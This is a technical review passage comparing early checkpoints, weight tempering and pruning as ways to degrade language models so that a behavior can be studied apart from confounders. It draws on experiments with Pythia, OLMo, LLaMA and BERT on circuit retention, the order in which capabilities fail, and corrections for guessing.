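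The comment that Vaintrob was answering also suggested that some mechanisms, possibly including in-context learning, might work only once a model is good enough to support them. Tempering such a model slightly could destroy the mechanism entirely, and a cruder one might take over its function. The tempered model would then be misleading for the same reason as an early checkpoint that gets the right answers by a different method.

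### A bracket circuit in Pythia 1B

Tempering can keep a model's important circuits only if the geometry of the loss reflects what those circuits do. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested this on all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, using the task of closing nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The final model ranked the correct closing bracket first among all tokens 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point. When only the four closing brackets were compared, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

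Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit through interventions, without using the geometry. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP blocks, arranged in five stages. Early components identify each bracket and track which ones are still open. Later components determine which type has to close next, choose the matching bracket, and adjust the final prediction. Removing the directions that represent the open brackets lowered accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing the same number of random directions hardly changed it.

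They then measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in each component's weights. Changes in this sensitivity between neighboring checkpoints tended to accompany changes in the effect of ablating the component. The median correlation was 0.51 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

Most of this correlation reflects a trend across the whole model, which weakens its support for tempering. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between each component's sensitivity and the typical ablation effect across all components. Sensitivity is therefore a much better indicator of when the model's components become important than of which ones do.

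Another measure, closer to the LLC, counts how many directions in a component's weights are steep enough to matter at a given temperature. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those in it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grew in importance mostly along directions that the data already constrained. If so, a behavior can come to reduce the loss more without a matching rise in how much it adds to the LLC, and under the retention rule it should then survive at higher temperatures.

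The count also kept growing as the temperature fell, whereas an exact LLC would stay fixed. In the coldest part of the range, a hundredfold increase in nβ raised the count about sixteenfold. In Pythia 1B, the k in the retention rule would depend on the temperature, and the steepness of the directions had no gap that would separate behaviors with low k from those with high k.

### When the sampler moves too far

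Ji and colleagues also checked what standard Langevin sampling does to a model of this size. They sampled single components and the full model at four checkpoints, with 160 updates per run. In the table, a displacement of 3 means the weights moved by three times their typical size. The loss is the full final model's loss on closing brackets, which was 1.38 before sampling.

| Sampling settings | Median displacement | Loss after sampling |
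|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, small steps | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| Standard settings, steps ten times as large | 6.9 | 3.42 |
| Very high temperature, weak pull toward w* | 4.8 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull toward w* | 0.08 | 1.41 |

All the runs with the first three settings left the region where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged. With the standard settings, γ was 100, which would let each weight move by about 0.1, several times the size of a typical weight in this model. At the very high temperature, the model's loss was only slightly better than 10.8, the loss from assigning equal probability to every token.

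Changed predictions are a problem when estimating the LLC, which describes the immediate surroundings of w*, but not necessarily when the goal is a weaker model. The first row is more worrying for that goal, because the loss fell. The gradient steps had in effect fine-tuned the model on the bracket examples, so the samples were not degraded versions of the original and may even have contained new circuits.

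The first two rows also differ greatly in loss, although they use the same temperature and γ. If the sampler had settled into the distribution p(w), the step size should have made little difference. The runs were short, and a longer run with smaller steps might work better, but a Langevin sampler can finish without an error and still not produce samples from the intended distribution.

Holding the weights closer to w* created the opposite problem. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions made the loss term negligible, so the samples were just the trained weights plus noise of a fixed size, which no longer favors behaviors that reduce the loss a lot relative to their complexity. Ji and colleagues avoided both problems by fixing the permitted region in advance and discarding samples outside it. Their measurements near w* were reliable, but the region by design contains no substantially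 degraded model.

Their evidence comes from one model and mostly from artificial strings of brackets. At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate ranked the components similarly to ablation on the artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Deleting the directions that matter least

The closest test on actual behaviors is *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), which removes weight directions instead of adding noise to them. It edits language models according to the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

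A single memorized example usually produces high curvature, because a small change to the weights can make the model get the exact answer wrong. But different examples depend on different directions in weight space. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for one example and zero for the rest. Averaged over all the examples, the first has a curvature of 1 and the second only 0.1, so the direction that matters for just one example looks flat.

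Tempering treats these directions differently too. If the loss is quadratic, the noise in a direction with average curvature μ has a standard deviation of

1/√(nβμ + γ).

With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, this is about 0.01 for the shared direction and 0.03 for the other. The edit by Merullo and colleagues is a blunter version of the same idea:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix, record which patterns of input are common and which patterns of output affect the loss most.
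2. Write the matrix as a sum of components that each link one input pattern to one output pattern. Estimate a component's curvature by multiplying the strengths of its two patterns.
3. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

Tempering was applied to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo 2 7B. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

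| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93% to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

The edit did relatively little harm to the model's general performance. Its perplexity on a broad sample of text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of 0.18 nats per token. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for memorized training passages and from 99.9% to 16.1% for famous historical quotations.

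These results largely match what Vaintrob expects of tempering. Factual recall followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling most on rarer facts. The model's accuracy on countries' largest cities stayed about the same, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives dropped by 78%.

The edit impaired arithmetic, even though addition is a general rule. In one word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may depend on directions with few other uses. Researchers could use the edited model to study logical reasoning without recitation, but the original would be better for studying addition.

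A model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, so keeping 95% of its original accuracy can mean losing more than 5% of the skill. The researchers used labeled examples of memorized text to choose which layers to edit. The tests don't show whether the edited model reasons with the same circuits as before.

The curvature ranking may not be essential either. In the 7B model, deleting the smallest singular values of the weight matrices in one layer reduced recitation almost as much, at a similar perplexity, and requires no data. In contrast, a method that trained the model to forget particular passages left 60% of the historical quotations intact.

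An image classifier provides the clearest example of uncovering a hidden mechanism. Merullo and colleagues trained it with random labels on 10% of the images, which it could learn only by memorizing. The edit reduced how often it gave the memorized label for these images from 82% to 3.5%, and increased how often it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. The classifier had evidently learned to recognize many of these images, but memorization had overridden the result. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67% to 72%.

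### Experiments that use tempering itself

No published study seems to have used tempering to isolate a behavior, by adding noise to a model until a confounder disappears and then analyzing the circuit that remains. But researchers have used tempered samples for related purposes.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, used noisy weights to find which inputs a network processes in similar ways. They sampled the weights at one temperature and checked whether the losses on two inputs rose and fell together. In a small transformer trained on modular addition and modular division, the losses on two problems of the same type often did, while those on an addition problem and a division problem were almost unrelated. The same test could show in advance whether a behavior and its confounder depend on the same weights, although it doesn't remove either one. If they do, noise will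 probably damage both.

Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, varied the temperature itself, in three small statistical models. One was a network with ten hidden units. Plummer measured the effective number of active units as

(s₁ + … + s₁₀)² / (s₁² + … + s₁₀²),

where each s is the strength of one unit. Two equally strong units and eight silent ones give a value of 2. The number changed smoothly with temperature, and it varied most between samples around the point where the network was shifting from one structure to another. This fits Vaintrob's expectation that mechanisms fade gradually.

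The network had more active units at higher temperatures, because units that the data no longer constrained took on random weights instead of becoming inactive. Plummer's samples were not tied to a trained network, so the effect may be weaker near w*. Still, tempering may replace a confounder with noise, which could make activation patching and linear probes harder to interpret.

Plummer also uses a formula that could make a temperature sweep cheaper. For any behavior score B,

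d(average B)/d(nβ) = −Cov(B, L),

where the covariance is taken over samples at a single temperature. If samples with a higher loss tend to score worse on B, then B will weaken as the model gets hotter. A researcher could calculate this for both the behavior and the confounder, then move toward temperatures where only the confounder is fading. The formula holds only if the samples really come from p(w), which the standard settings did not achieve in Pythia 1B.

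## Degrading a model by removing weights, called pruning

Pruning also starts from the finished model, but it needs no sampler. Sparsity, the share of weights set to zero, serves as the dial in Vaintrob's recipe. Engineers developed pruning to make models cheaper to run, so there is far more evidence about what it removes than about what tempering removes. But most of that evidence comes from people who wanted to preserve every behavior rather than isolate one.

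### Three rules for choosing weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. This ignores the size of the inputs that the weights multiply, which varies enormously in large language models. As Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, point out, a few internal features are about 100 times larger than typical ones. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by

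score = |w| × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the weight's input across a sample of text. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights leading into each output unit. A weight of 0.1 on inputs of size 10 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.5 on inputs of size 1 scores 0.5. If one of the two has to go, magnitude pruning removes the first and Wanda removes the second.

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, also consider how well the remaining weights can make up for a missing one. The error from removing weight m is

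error = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ,

where the matrix H records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. If the inputs are unrelated, this is the square of the Wanda score, so the two rules agree. If they are related, SparseGPT can adjust other weights to compensate. Suppose two inputs of size 1 have a correlation of 0.9, and one of them has a weight of 0.5. Deleting that weight alone causes a squared error of 0.25. SparseGPT also raises the other input's weight by 0.45, which reduces the error to about 0.05.

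The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks after Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in two LLaMA models.

| Pruning rule | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Magnitude | 46.9% | 62.7% |
| Wanda | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| SparseGPT | 54.9% | 66.3% |

Wanda and SparseGPT preserve accuracy about equally well, but Wanda has an advantage for interpretability. Its surviving weights keep their original values, so the pruned model is part of the original. SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights, which could create connections that the original lacked, and Vaintrob wanted to degrade models in a way that adds few new circuits.

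Both methods need sample text, usually 128 passages from the web, and the choice of text affects what the model can still do after pruning. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) improved the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50% by using reasoning examples as the sample. A researcher could protect behavior B by using prompts that require it. But this would also protect any confounder that the same prompts activate, and it conflicts with Vaintrob's advice to use a degradation method that wasn't designed for the experiment.

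### Recalling facts and using the prompt

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pruning harms some abilities before others. Models answered factual questions with and without the relevant information in the prompt. In another test, the prompt contradicted the real answer with a made-up one, which the models had to give. The models also saw 32 labeled lists of four numbers and had to work out the rule to label a new list.

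The table shows how much SparseGPT could prune before average accuracy across four models fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| What the model had to use | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Facts from memory | 30% to 40% |
| Facts in the prompt | 50% to 60% |
| Made-up answers in the prompt | 70% |
| Labeled examples in the prompt | 60% to 70% |

Jin and colleagues suggest that storing more facts requires more weights, while a small set of weights could support many kinds of learning from the prompt. They propose using pruning to find that small set.

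Guessing makes the 5% limit more lenient for the labeling tasks. If accuracy with two possible labels falls from 80% to 76%, the model stays within the limit but loses 13% of its advantage over guessing. This can't explain the whole contrast, because the ability to give the made-up answers survived the most pruning, even though those answers had to match exactly, just like the answers from memory.

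Pruning even raised one model's accuracy on the made-up answers by 9.7%. The remembered fact is a confounder in this test, so pruning may have weakened the model's memory of the fact without harming its ability to read the prompt. Jin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but someone trying to isolate a behavior would want this kind of result.

*Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) found a similar contrast between answering from memory and answering from the prompt. Later findings were harder to reconcile. Von Rad and colleagues reported that compressed models mostly kept their knowledge but lost reasoning. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) found that compression removed a larger share of models' knowledge about popular entities than about obscure ones. These studies used different tasks, answer formats and scoring, so it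 was unclear which of these differences affected the results.

### A shared order of failure

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) varied these factors separately. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and registered their main predictions in advance. Four of their seven kinds of damage were random: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing MLP neurons and removing layers. The other three were two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and a quantization method, GPTQ, which stores weights with fewer bits instead of removing them.

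The 16 tasks included adding two-digit numbers, naming capitals, looking up a code in the prompt and answering benchmark questions. For each task, a model had to choose from a list of candidates, write only the answer, put the answer in a JSON object (a standard data format), or write the answer twice.

To compare tasks fairly, Wang and Bagci measured the share of each model's advantage over guessing that remained after damage d:

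c(d) = (a(d) − κ) / (a(0) − κ),

where a(d) is accuracy after the damage, a(0) is the original accuracy, and κ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A drop from 90% to 70% leaves 50% of the advantage on a yes-or-no question, but 78% on a question that the model can't guess.

They then fitted the formula

c(d) ≈ exp(−n h(d)).

Here h(d) is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of each task in each format. At h = 0.5, a task with n = 0.5 keeps 78% of its advantage and one with n = 2 keeps 37%. At h = 1, they keep 61% and 14%. Stronger damage lowers both scores but never reverses their order. The formula explained 70% to 95% of the variance when fitted separately to each model and kind of damage.

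Different kinds of damage affected tasks in largely the same order, which the formula alone does not require. Within a model, task fragilities under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. The correlation between fragilities under compression and under random damage was 0.875. It was still 0.73 without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, so a few extreme tasks don't account for the result.

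Wanda and SparseGPT choose weights by their effect on sample text. This mainly allowed the models to lose more weights before reaching similar damage, rather than producing a different order. To cover the range from mild to severe damage, Wang and Bagci zeroed 0.5% to 24% of weights at random, compared with 17% to 75% under Wanda.

### What makes an answer fragile

The best predictor of a task's fragility was its answer margin in the undamaged model. The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer, averaged over the task's questions. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the most probable wrong answer 0.2, the margin is ln 3, or about 1.1. Every model failed earlier on tasks with smaller margins, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variance in task fragility. It was a better predictor than original accuracy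 in six of seven models. Two tasks can therefore have the same accuracy in the undamaged model but fail at different amounts of pruning.

Wang and Bagci give a mathematical reason for this:

1. Damage shifts the gap between the correct answer and its closest rival by a random amount of typical size σ. The model still answers correctly if the shift doesn't cancel the margin.
2. The chance of surviving therefore depends only on the margin divided by σ.
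3. The fitted formula multiplies a number for the task, n, by a number for the damage, h. A function of margin/σ can split in this way only if it is a power law, so n must be proportional to 1/μ^β, where μ is the task's typical margin.

Their estimates of β had a median of 1.95 but ranged from 0.74 to 3.07 across models. If β is 2, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile.

Within a task, models lost facts with rare answers first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each country and its capital appeared together in a large collection of training text. Among capitals that a model answered correctly before pruning, this count had a median correlation of 0.42 with survival under pruning. The frequency of the answer was a similarly good predictor on science questions (0.38), but not when the model only had to look up a code in the prompt (0.08). *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks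 Forget?* reported a related pattern in 2019, finding that pruned image classifiers did worst on unusual examples.

The answer format also mattered. For each format, the table gives the median fragility under compression and the share of a model's advantage that the formula predicts will remain when 90% remains for choosing from a list.

| Required answer | Fragility relative to choosing | Predicted share kept |
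|---|---|---|
| Choose from a list | 1 | 90% |
| Write only the answer | 1.4 | 86% |
| Write it in JSON | 2.1 | 80% |
| Write it twice | 6.5 | 50% |

When pruning damages a model's ability to follow a template, the resulting drop in scores can look like lost knowledge. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format broke the required template, and 79% of those responses contained the correct answer. The models had therefore produced the right answer in about two-thirds of the cases scored as wrong.

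### Why earlier studies disagreed

Correcting for guessing changes what pruning appears to preserve. The table applies the correction to von Rad and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.1 8B after Wanda removed half of the model's weights. GSM8K consists of math problems with written solutions, and the other tests have four options per question.

| Test | Before pruning | After pruning | Share of score kept | Share of advantage over guessing kept |
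|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1% | 68.2% | 86% | 80% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 61.4% | 40.6% | 66% | 43% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science reasoning) | 33.3% | 23.3% | 70% | None |
| GSM8K (math) | 76.8% | 19.5% | 25% | 25% |

Pruning cut the model's MMLU score by more than half after correcting for guessing, compared with only a third before the correction. The pruned model did no better than guessing on GPQA-Diamond, although its uncorrected score seemed to hold up well. The GSM8K score still fell more than the corrected MMLU score. This may reflect GSM8K's long written answers as well as its reasoning, since the two tests differ in both.

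The same problem affects one test in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023). *Junk DNA Hypothesis* found that pruning reduced MMLU scores more when the questions had more options, and took this as evidence that pruning harms difficult tasks first. It measured each drop as a percentage of the original score. Suppose a model scores 75% with two options and 50% with four, then loses all its knowledge and guesses. Its scores fall to 50% and 25%, which count as drops of 33% and 50%, although the loss is complete in both cases. This objection doesn't apply where the paper defined difficulty in other ways, such as by the length of the text containing the answer, and pruning also did more harm to the harder tasks there.

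The result about popular entities may have a different explanation. Wu and colleagues grouped questions by the popularity of the entity they asked about, whereas Wang and Bagci found that the frequency of the answer mattered. Among capitals equally common in the training text, those of well-known countries were no more likely to survive pruning. Wu and colleagues also included answers that a model might have got right by giving a common default. Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of questions about popular entities, all from knowledge, and 10% of questions about obscure ones, half from knowledge and half by luck. If pruning removes half the knowledge and leaves the lucky answers, the scores fall to 25% and 7.5%. The model would then appear to keep 50% of its knowledge about popular entities and 75% about obscure ones. Wang and Bagci did not test this explanation on Wu and colleagues' data.

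When 13 published rankings of which tasks fail first were recalculated to correct for guessing or to compare tasks in the same format, the gaps between tasks shrank, disappeared or reversed in nine of them. Much of the disagreement between rankings therefore came from how researchers measured the damage. "Fact recall" is also too broad to have a single place in the order, since models kept the capitals of well-known countries much longer than the knowledge that MMLU tests.

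### Where the shared order breaks down

Several of the registered predictions failed. Different models lost tasks in a similar order under Wanda or SparseGPT, with median correlations of about 0.92, but under GPTQ the correlation was only 0.095, so a researcher can't use one model's order under GPTQ to predict another's. Within each model, the order under GPTQ still roughly matched the order under random damage. Results from random damage to other model families also helped predict accuracy under GPTQ. Wang and Bagci used four tasks to estimate how strongly GPTQ had damaged a model, then used the random-damage results to predict its accuracy on the other 12. The median error was about 12 percentage points, compared with 21 for assuming that every task loses the same share of its advantage.

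The order was also weaker for long answers. Wang and Bagci tested written mathematical reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calling (writing a command for another program) in four models. They predicted that at least 12 of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep roughly the same position in the order under noise and under Wanda, but only 10 did. Mathematical reasoning became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. In function calling, 68% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77% of those failures had the right function and arguments.

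Another test removed a block of layers near the end of the model instead of random layers. Only three models gave usable results. In one, Qwen2.5-7B, the order in which behaviors were lost had almost no correlation with the order under noise (−0.04), although the orders under the random kinds of damage correlated at 0.90. The shared order may apply only to damage spread throughout the network, so pruning one part of a model could still remove a different set of behaviors.

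### Would pruning remove the confounder?

The fitted formula shows how different two behaviors must be for pruning to separate them. Suppose a researcher wants to keep at least 90% of behavior B and at most 10% of confounder C. The fragility of C must then be at least

ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 22

times that of B. Even the gap between choosing an answer and writing it twice is only a factor of 6.5 under compression. With that ratio, C would still keep half its strength when B kept 90%. Pruning spread across the whole model will usually weaken a confounder without removing it, much as Vaintrob expects of tempering.

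The confounder may also be the more robust of the two, because pruning removes weakly held answers first and a model can hold a shortcut very securely. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) pruned BERT while fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge" share every word but mean different things.

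With 60% of the weights removed, accuracy on ordinary examples fell only from 84.2% to 83.4%. On HANS, where guessing would give 50%, it fell from 59.8% to 52.8%. The model lost about 70% of its small advantage over guessing on the examples that required more than the shortcut. Someone who pruned this model to study sentence meaning would have removed most of the ability they wanted to study and kept the shortcut.

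Fine-tuning and pruning happened together in this experiment, so the pruned model may have learned the shortcut more strongly instead of just losing the alternative. Pruning does not always favor shortcuts or make models less robust. *A Winning Hand* (2021) argues that compression can improve an image classifier's accuracy on corrupted images if the original network is large enough.

Researchers can also use pruning to target a known confounder. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that removes neurons associated with dataset shortcuts from a single layer. The method doesn't rely on the general order in which behaviors fail under pruning, but it requires examples that reveal the shortcut.

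Before pruning a model for an interpretability experiment, a researcher can measure how quickly B and C decline under a few levels of random damage. The tests for B and C should use the same answer format, correct for guessing, and count template errors separately. If C declines much faster, pruning may help. Wang and Bagci found that individual facts' survival under random damage predicted their survival under Wanda pruning, with a median correlation of 0.69, so this check could help a researcher avoid pruning that damages B more than C.

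### Retraining a pruned model

Engineers often retrain a pruned model to recover its accuracy. For interpretability, this can undo the isolation or replace the original mechanism with a new one. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to label names of people, places and organizations. They ranked its neurons by how strongly each responded to place names, removed the top half, and trained the model again. Its F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms, changed as follows:

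| Stage | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 |
| After pruning | 0.034 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 |

In the retrained model, the concept of place names had moved toward earlier layers, often into neurons that had already responded to similar concepts. Some of those neurons now represented a mixture of old and new concepts. The retrained model nearly matched the original's score, but a circuit found in it might not exist in the original.

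In another model, the F1 score fell from 0.434 to 0.385 after pruning, then rose to 0.507 after eight epochs of retraining. The final score was higher than the original, so retraining had taught the model something new as well as repairing the damage. The extra training alone could explain this gain, since the original model had only three epochs of fine-tuning.

Yin and colleagues pruned small weights from a language model and kept them at zero during fine-tuning, and the model did not recover its lost performance on difficult tasks. Retraining can therefore bring back the confounder while leaving the target behavior damaged. A researcher who wants a weaker version of the original model should study the pruned model without retraining it, even if its scores are lower.

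## Checkpoints, tempering and pruning compared

An early checkpoint, tempering and pruning can all produce models with the same loss, but those models will lack different behaviors. An early checkpoint lacks what the network learned late. Tempering should remove behaviors that constrain many weights but reduce the loss only slightly. Pruning removes low-confidence answers first.

### Costs and side effects

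Checkpoints take no extra compute if the training team saved them, but recovering a missing one means repeating the run. Pruning and tempering need only the finished weights. Pruning takes little compute, since a rule like Wanda needs just a short sample of text. Tempering takes much more. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) needed about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU, to estimate one LLC for Pythia 6.9B, using 400 sampling steps split among four random walks. Ji and colleagues' walks on Pythia 1B were longer, at 160 steps each, and apparently had not settled.

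Of the three methods, early checkpoints are the most likely to show behavior that the final model lacks, because training can overwrite what a network learned earlier, as happened with the pronoun rule. Tempering and pruning start from the final model, but they can also add behavior it lacks. In Pythia 1B, the sampler lowered the loss on brackets, so it was partly training the model.

Pruned models can fall back on common answers. When Wang and Bagci damaged models, a small share of the wrong answers named another capital from the test. In 62% to 100% of those cases, depending on the model, the wrong capital was more common in training text than the right one. When models chose from a list, they picked the most common of the three wrong options in 48% to 62% of their errors, compared with 33% by chance. The original models probably had the same preference, but knowing the right answer overrode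 it. Studying the preference in a pruned model would therefore mean studying something that rarely decides the original model's answers.

### Expected effects on five kinds of behavior

In the table, "measured" means researchers have observed the effect in at least one model. "Predicted" means the effect follows from how the method works, but nobody seems to have tested it.

| Behavior | Early checkpoint | Tempering | Pruning |
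|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent surface pattern, such as favoring common words | Has it (measured) | Keeps it (predicted) | Keeps it, and errors drift toward it (measured) |
| Late general algorithm, such as adding several numbers | Lacks it (measured) | Keeps it if it saves enough loss for its complexity (predicted) | Weakens it, more so when it has more steps (measured) |
| Rare fact | Usually lacks it (predicted) | Loses it early (predicted) | Loses it before common facts (measured) |
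| Shortcut feature | Has it, often without the real feature (measured) | Keeps it (predicted) | Keeps it (measured in one BERT model) |
| Displaced rule, such as matching pronouns to names | Has it, although the final model doesn't (measured) | Doesn't bring it back (predicted) | Doesn't bring it back (predicted) |

The prediction that tempering keeps general algorithms learned late in training is the least certain, because Merullo and colleagues' edit, the tested method most similar to tempering, impaired mathematics. The same edit harmed recall of rare facts more than common ones, which supports the prediction for rare facts.

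Damage could also bring back a displaced rule if the final model still computes the rule but something else overrides the result, as memorized labels did in Merullo and colleagues' image classifier. The pronoun rule seems to be more thoroughly gone, because copying back any single component's output restored less than half of it.

None of the methods is likely to remove a shortcut that a model learned early, stores cheaply and holds securely.

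### Do models lose first what they learned last?

Surface patterns and shortcuts tend to emerge early in training and survive pruning, while long calculations emerge late and break easily when the model is pruned. If all behaviors followed this pattern, pruning would roughly reverse training. Pruning would then remove the same confounders as using an early checkpoint, so combining the two would add little to either one alone.

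No published study seems to have compared the order in which behaviors emerge during a language model's pretraining with the order in which pruning or noise removes them. A related paper, *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), describes tests for linguistic knowledge in pruned language models and tracks how efficiently a model can be pruned as pretraining proceeds.

Two published studies allow a rough comparison between the order in which models learn tasks and the order in which they lose them when damaged. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic last. Similarly, Wang and Bagci found that models had a large answer margin on copying a word, which usually goes with robustness, and that each extra number in a sum made addition more fragile. The match is weaker for world knowledge, which models learned after copying and string operations,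 because the capitals of well-known countries were among the most robust tasks in every model that Wang and Bagci damaged. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring, so this mismatch only weakly suggests that the orders differ.

Direct comparisons exist for much smaller networks. Munro and Cottrell, in *Interactions between Frequency Effects and Age of Acquisition Effects*, measured how robust each item was to damage as a function of when a small network learned it. Sohrabi (2019), in *Age of Acquisition Effect*, used a network of 344 units that learned to read Farsi words aloud:

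1. Train the network on 82 words for 150 epochs.
2. Add 87 new words and train for another 150 epochs, presenting the new words twice as often so that both groups get equal exposure overall.
3. Remove 5%, 10% or 20% of the hidden units at random, and repeat this 20 times.

Damage increased errors more for the words introduced later in training. Sohrabi chose which words came first, and when the groups were swapped, the new early group also had an advantage in an undamaged network, so the words' difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. However, the network already read the early words better before any damage. It may have lost the later words first because it had learned them less robustly, as Wang and Bagci's margins would also predict.

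*Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity* (Ellis and Lambon Ralph, 2000) attributes the advantage of items learned early to the network gradually becoming less able to change. This explanation depends on the training algorithm, since the advantage disappeared when Sohrabi switched to one that keeps the network more flexible.

People show a similar pattern. In *Semantic Cognition*, McClelland, Rogers and colleagues point out that children's concepts become more finely differentiated as the children develop, and that patients with semantic dementia lose this differentiation. A patient may no longer be able to tell a robin from a canary but still know that both are birds.

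For larger networks, the evidence comes from further training instead of pruning or noise. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found that image classifiers trained on new data rarely forgot the examples they had learned early. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) reports that when language models were fine-tuned on a task and then made to forget it, the examples learned first were typically forgotten last, though the correlation was modest. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly drew on abilities the models already had, so the order of learning may reflect the starting model more than the difficulty of the examples.

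A behavior's score right after the model learns it is also a poor guide to how long the behavior will last. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two ways of training a capability can look equivalent at first and then diverge substantially under later fine-tuning, depending partly on when the model is first trained on the relevant data. A researcher therefore has to damage the model to find out whether two behaviors with equal scores at a checkpoint are equally robust.

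### Compressibility across Pythia checkpoints

Urdshals and colleagues damaged checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000 of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tracked each model's overall loss but not its individual behaviors. Their main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they reduced the number of values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. If the loss rises this much while many values are still available, the checkpoint cannot be compressed much.

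They argue that the precision a model needs should rise with its LLC:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε),

where λ is the LLC, d is the number of weights and ε is the rise in loss that the researcher will accept. In a model with a high LLC, fewer nearby weight settings work well, so rounding has to be finer to land on one of them.

Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line relating the LLC to the precision needed explained at least 98% of the variance in each model. The other kinds of damage gave less regular results.

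| Damage | Result as the estimated LLC rose |
|---|---|
| Quantization | Tolerance fell along a nearly straight line |
| Factorization, which drops part of each matrix's singular values | Tolerance mostly fell, but leveled off late in the 6.9B model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Tolerance mostly fell |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple pattern, probably because the weights' sizes changed during training |
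| Removing attention heads | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison |

Urdshals and colleagues chose which heads to prune at random, whereas methods such as Wanda choose weights by their estimated importance. The team also retrained each pruned model for 1,000 steps and recorded the lowest training loss during retraining, so the pruning curves combine damage from pruning with recovery from retraining. The irregular curves therefore don't show that pruning in general is erratic.

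The quantization result has a more serious limitation. In most of the models, the LLC rose smoothly with the training step, and plotting tolerance against the step gave curves much like those for the LLC. The fit therefore can't show whether quantization tolerance depends on the LLC or on something else that changes during training, such as the size of the weights. Separating these explanations would require models trained for the same number of steps but with different LLCs.

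Models with equal training can differ in tolerance, so training length can't be the whole explanation. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, among 60-million-parameter OLMo models trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens, quantization did much more harm to those with more training. But sharpness-aware training, which favors weights whose loss rises slowly when they change, reduced the harm in these longer-trained models by a factor of two to three. The training data may matter too. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), a model that first trained on formal logic learned language skills sooner and withstood pruning better, although the researchers ran each condition only once. These results don't establish that the LLC explains the remaining differences.

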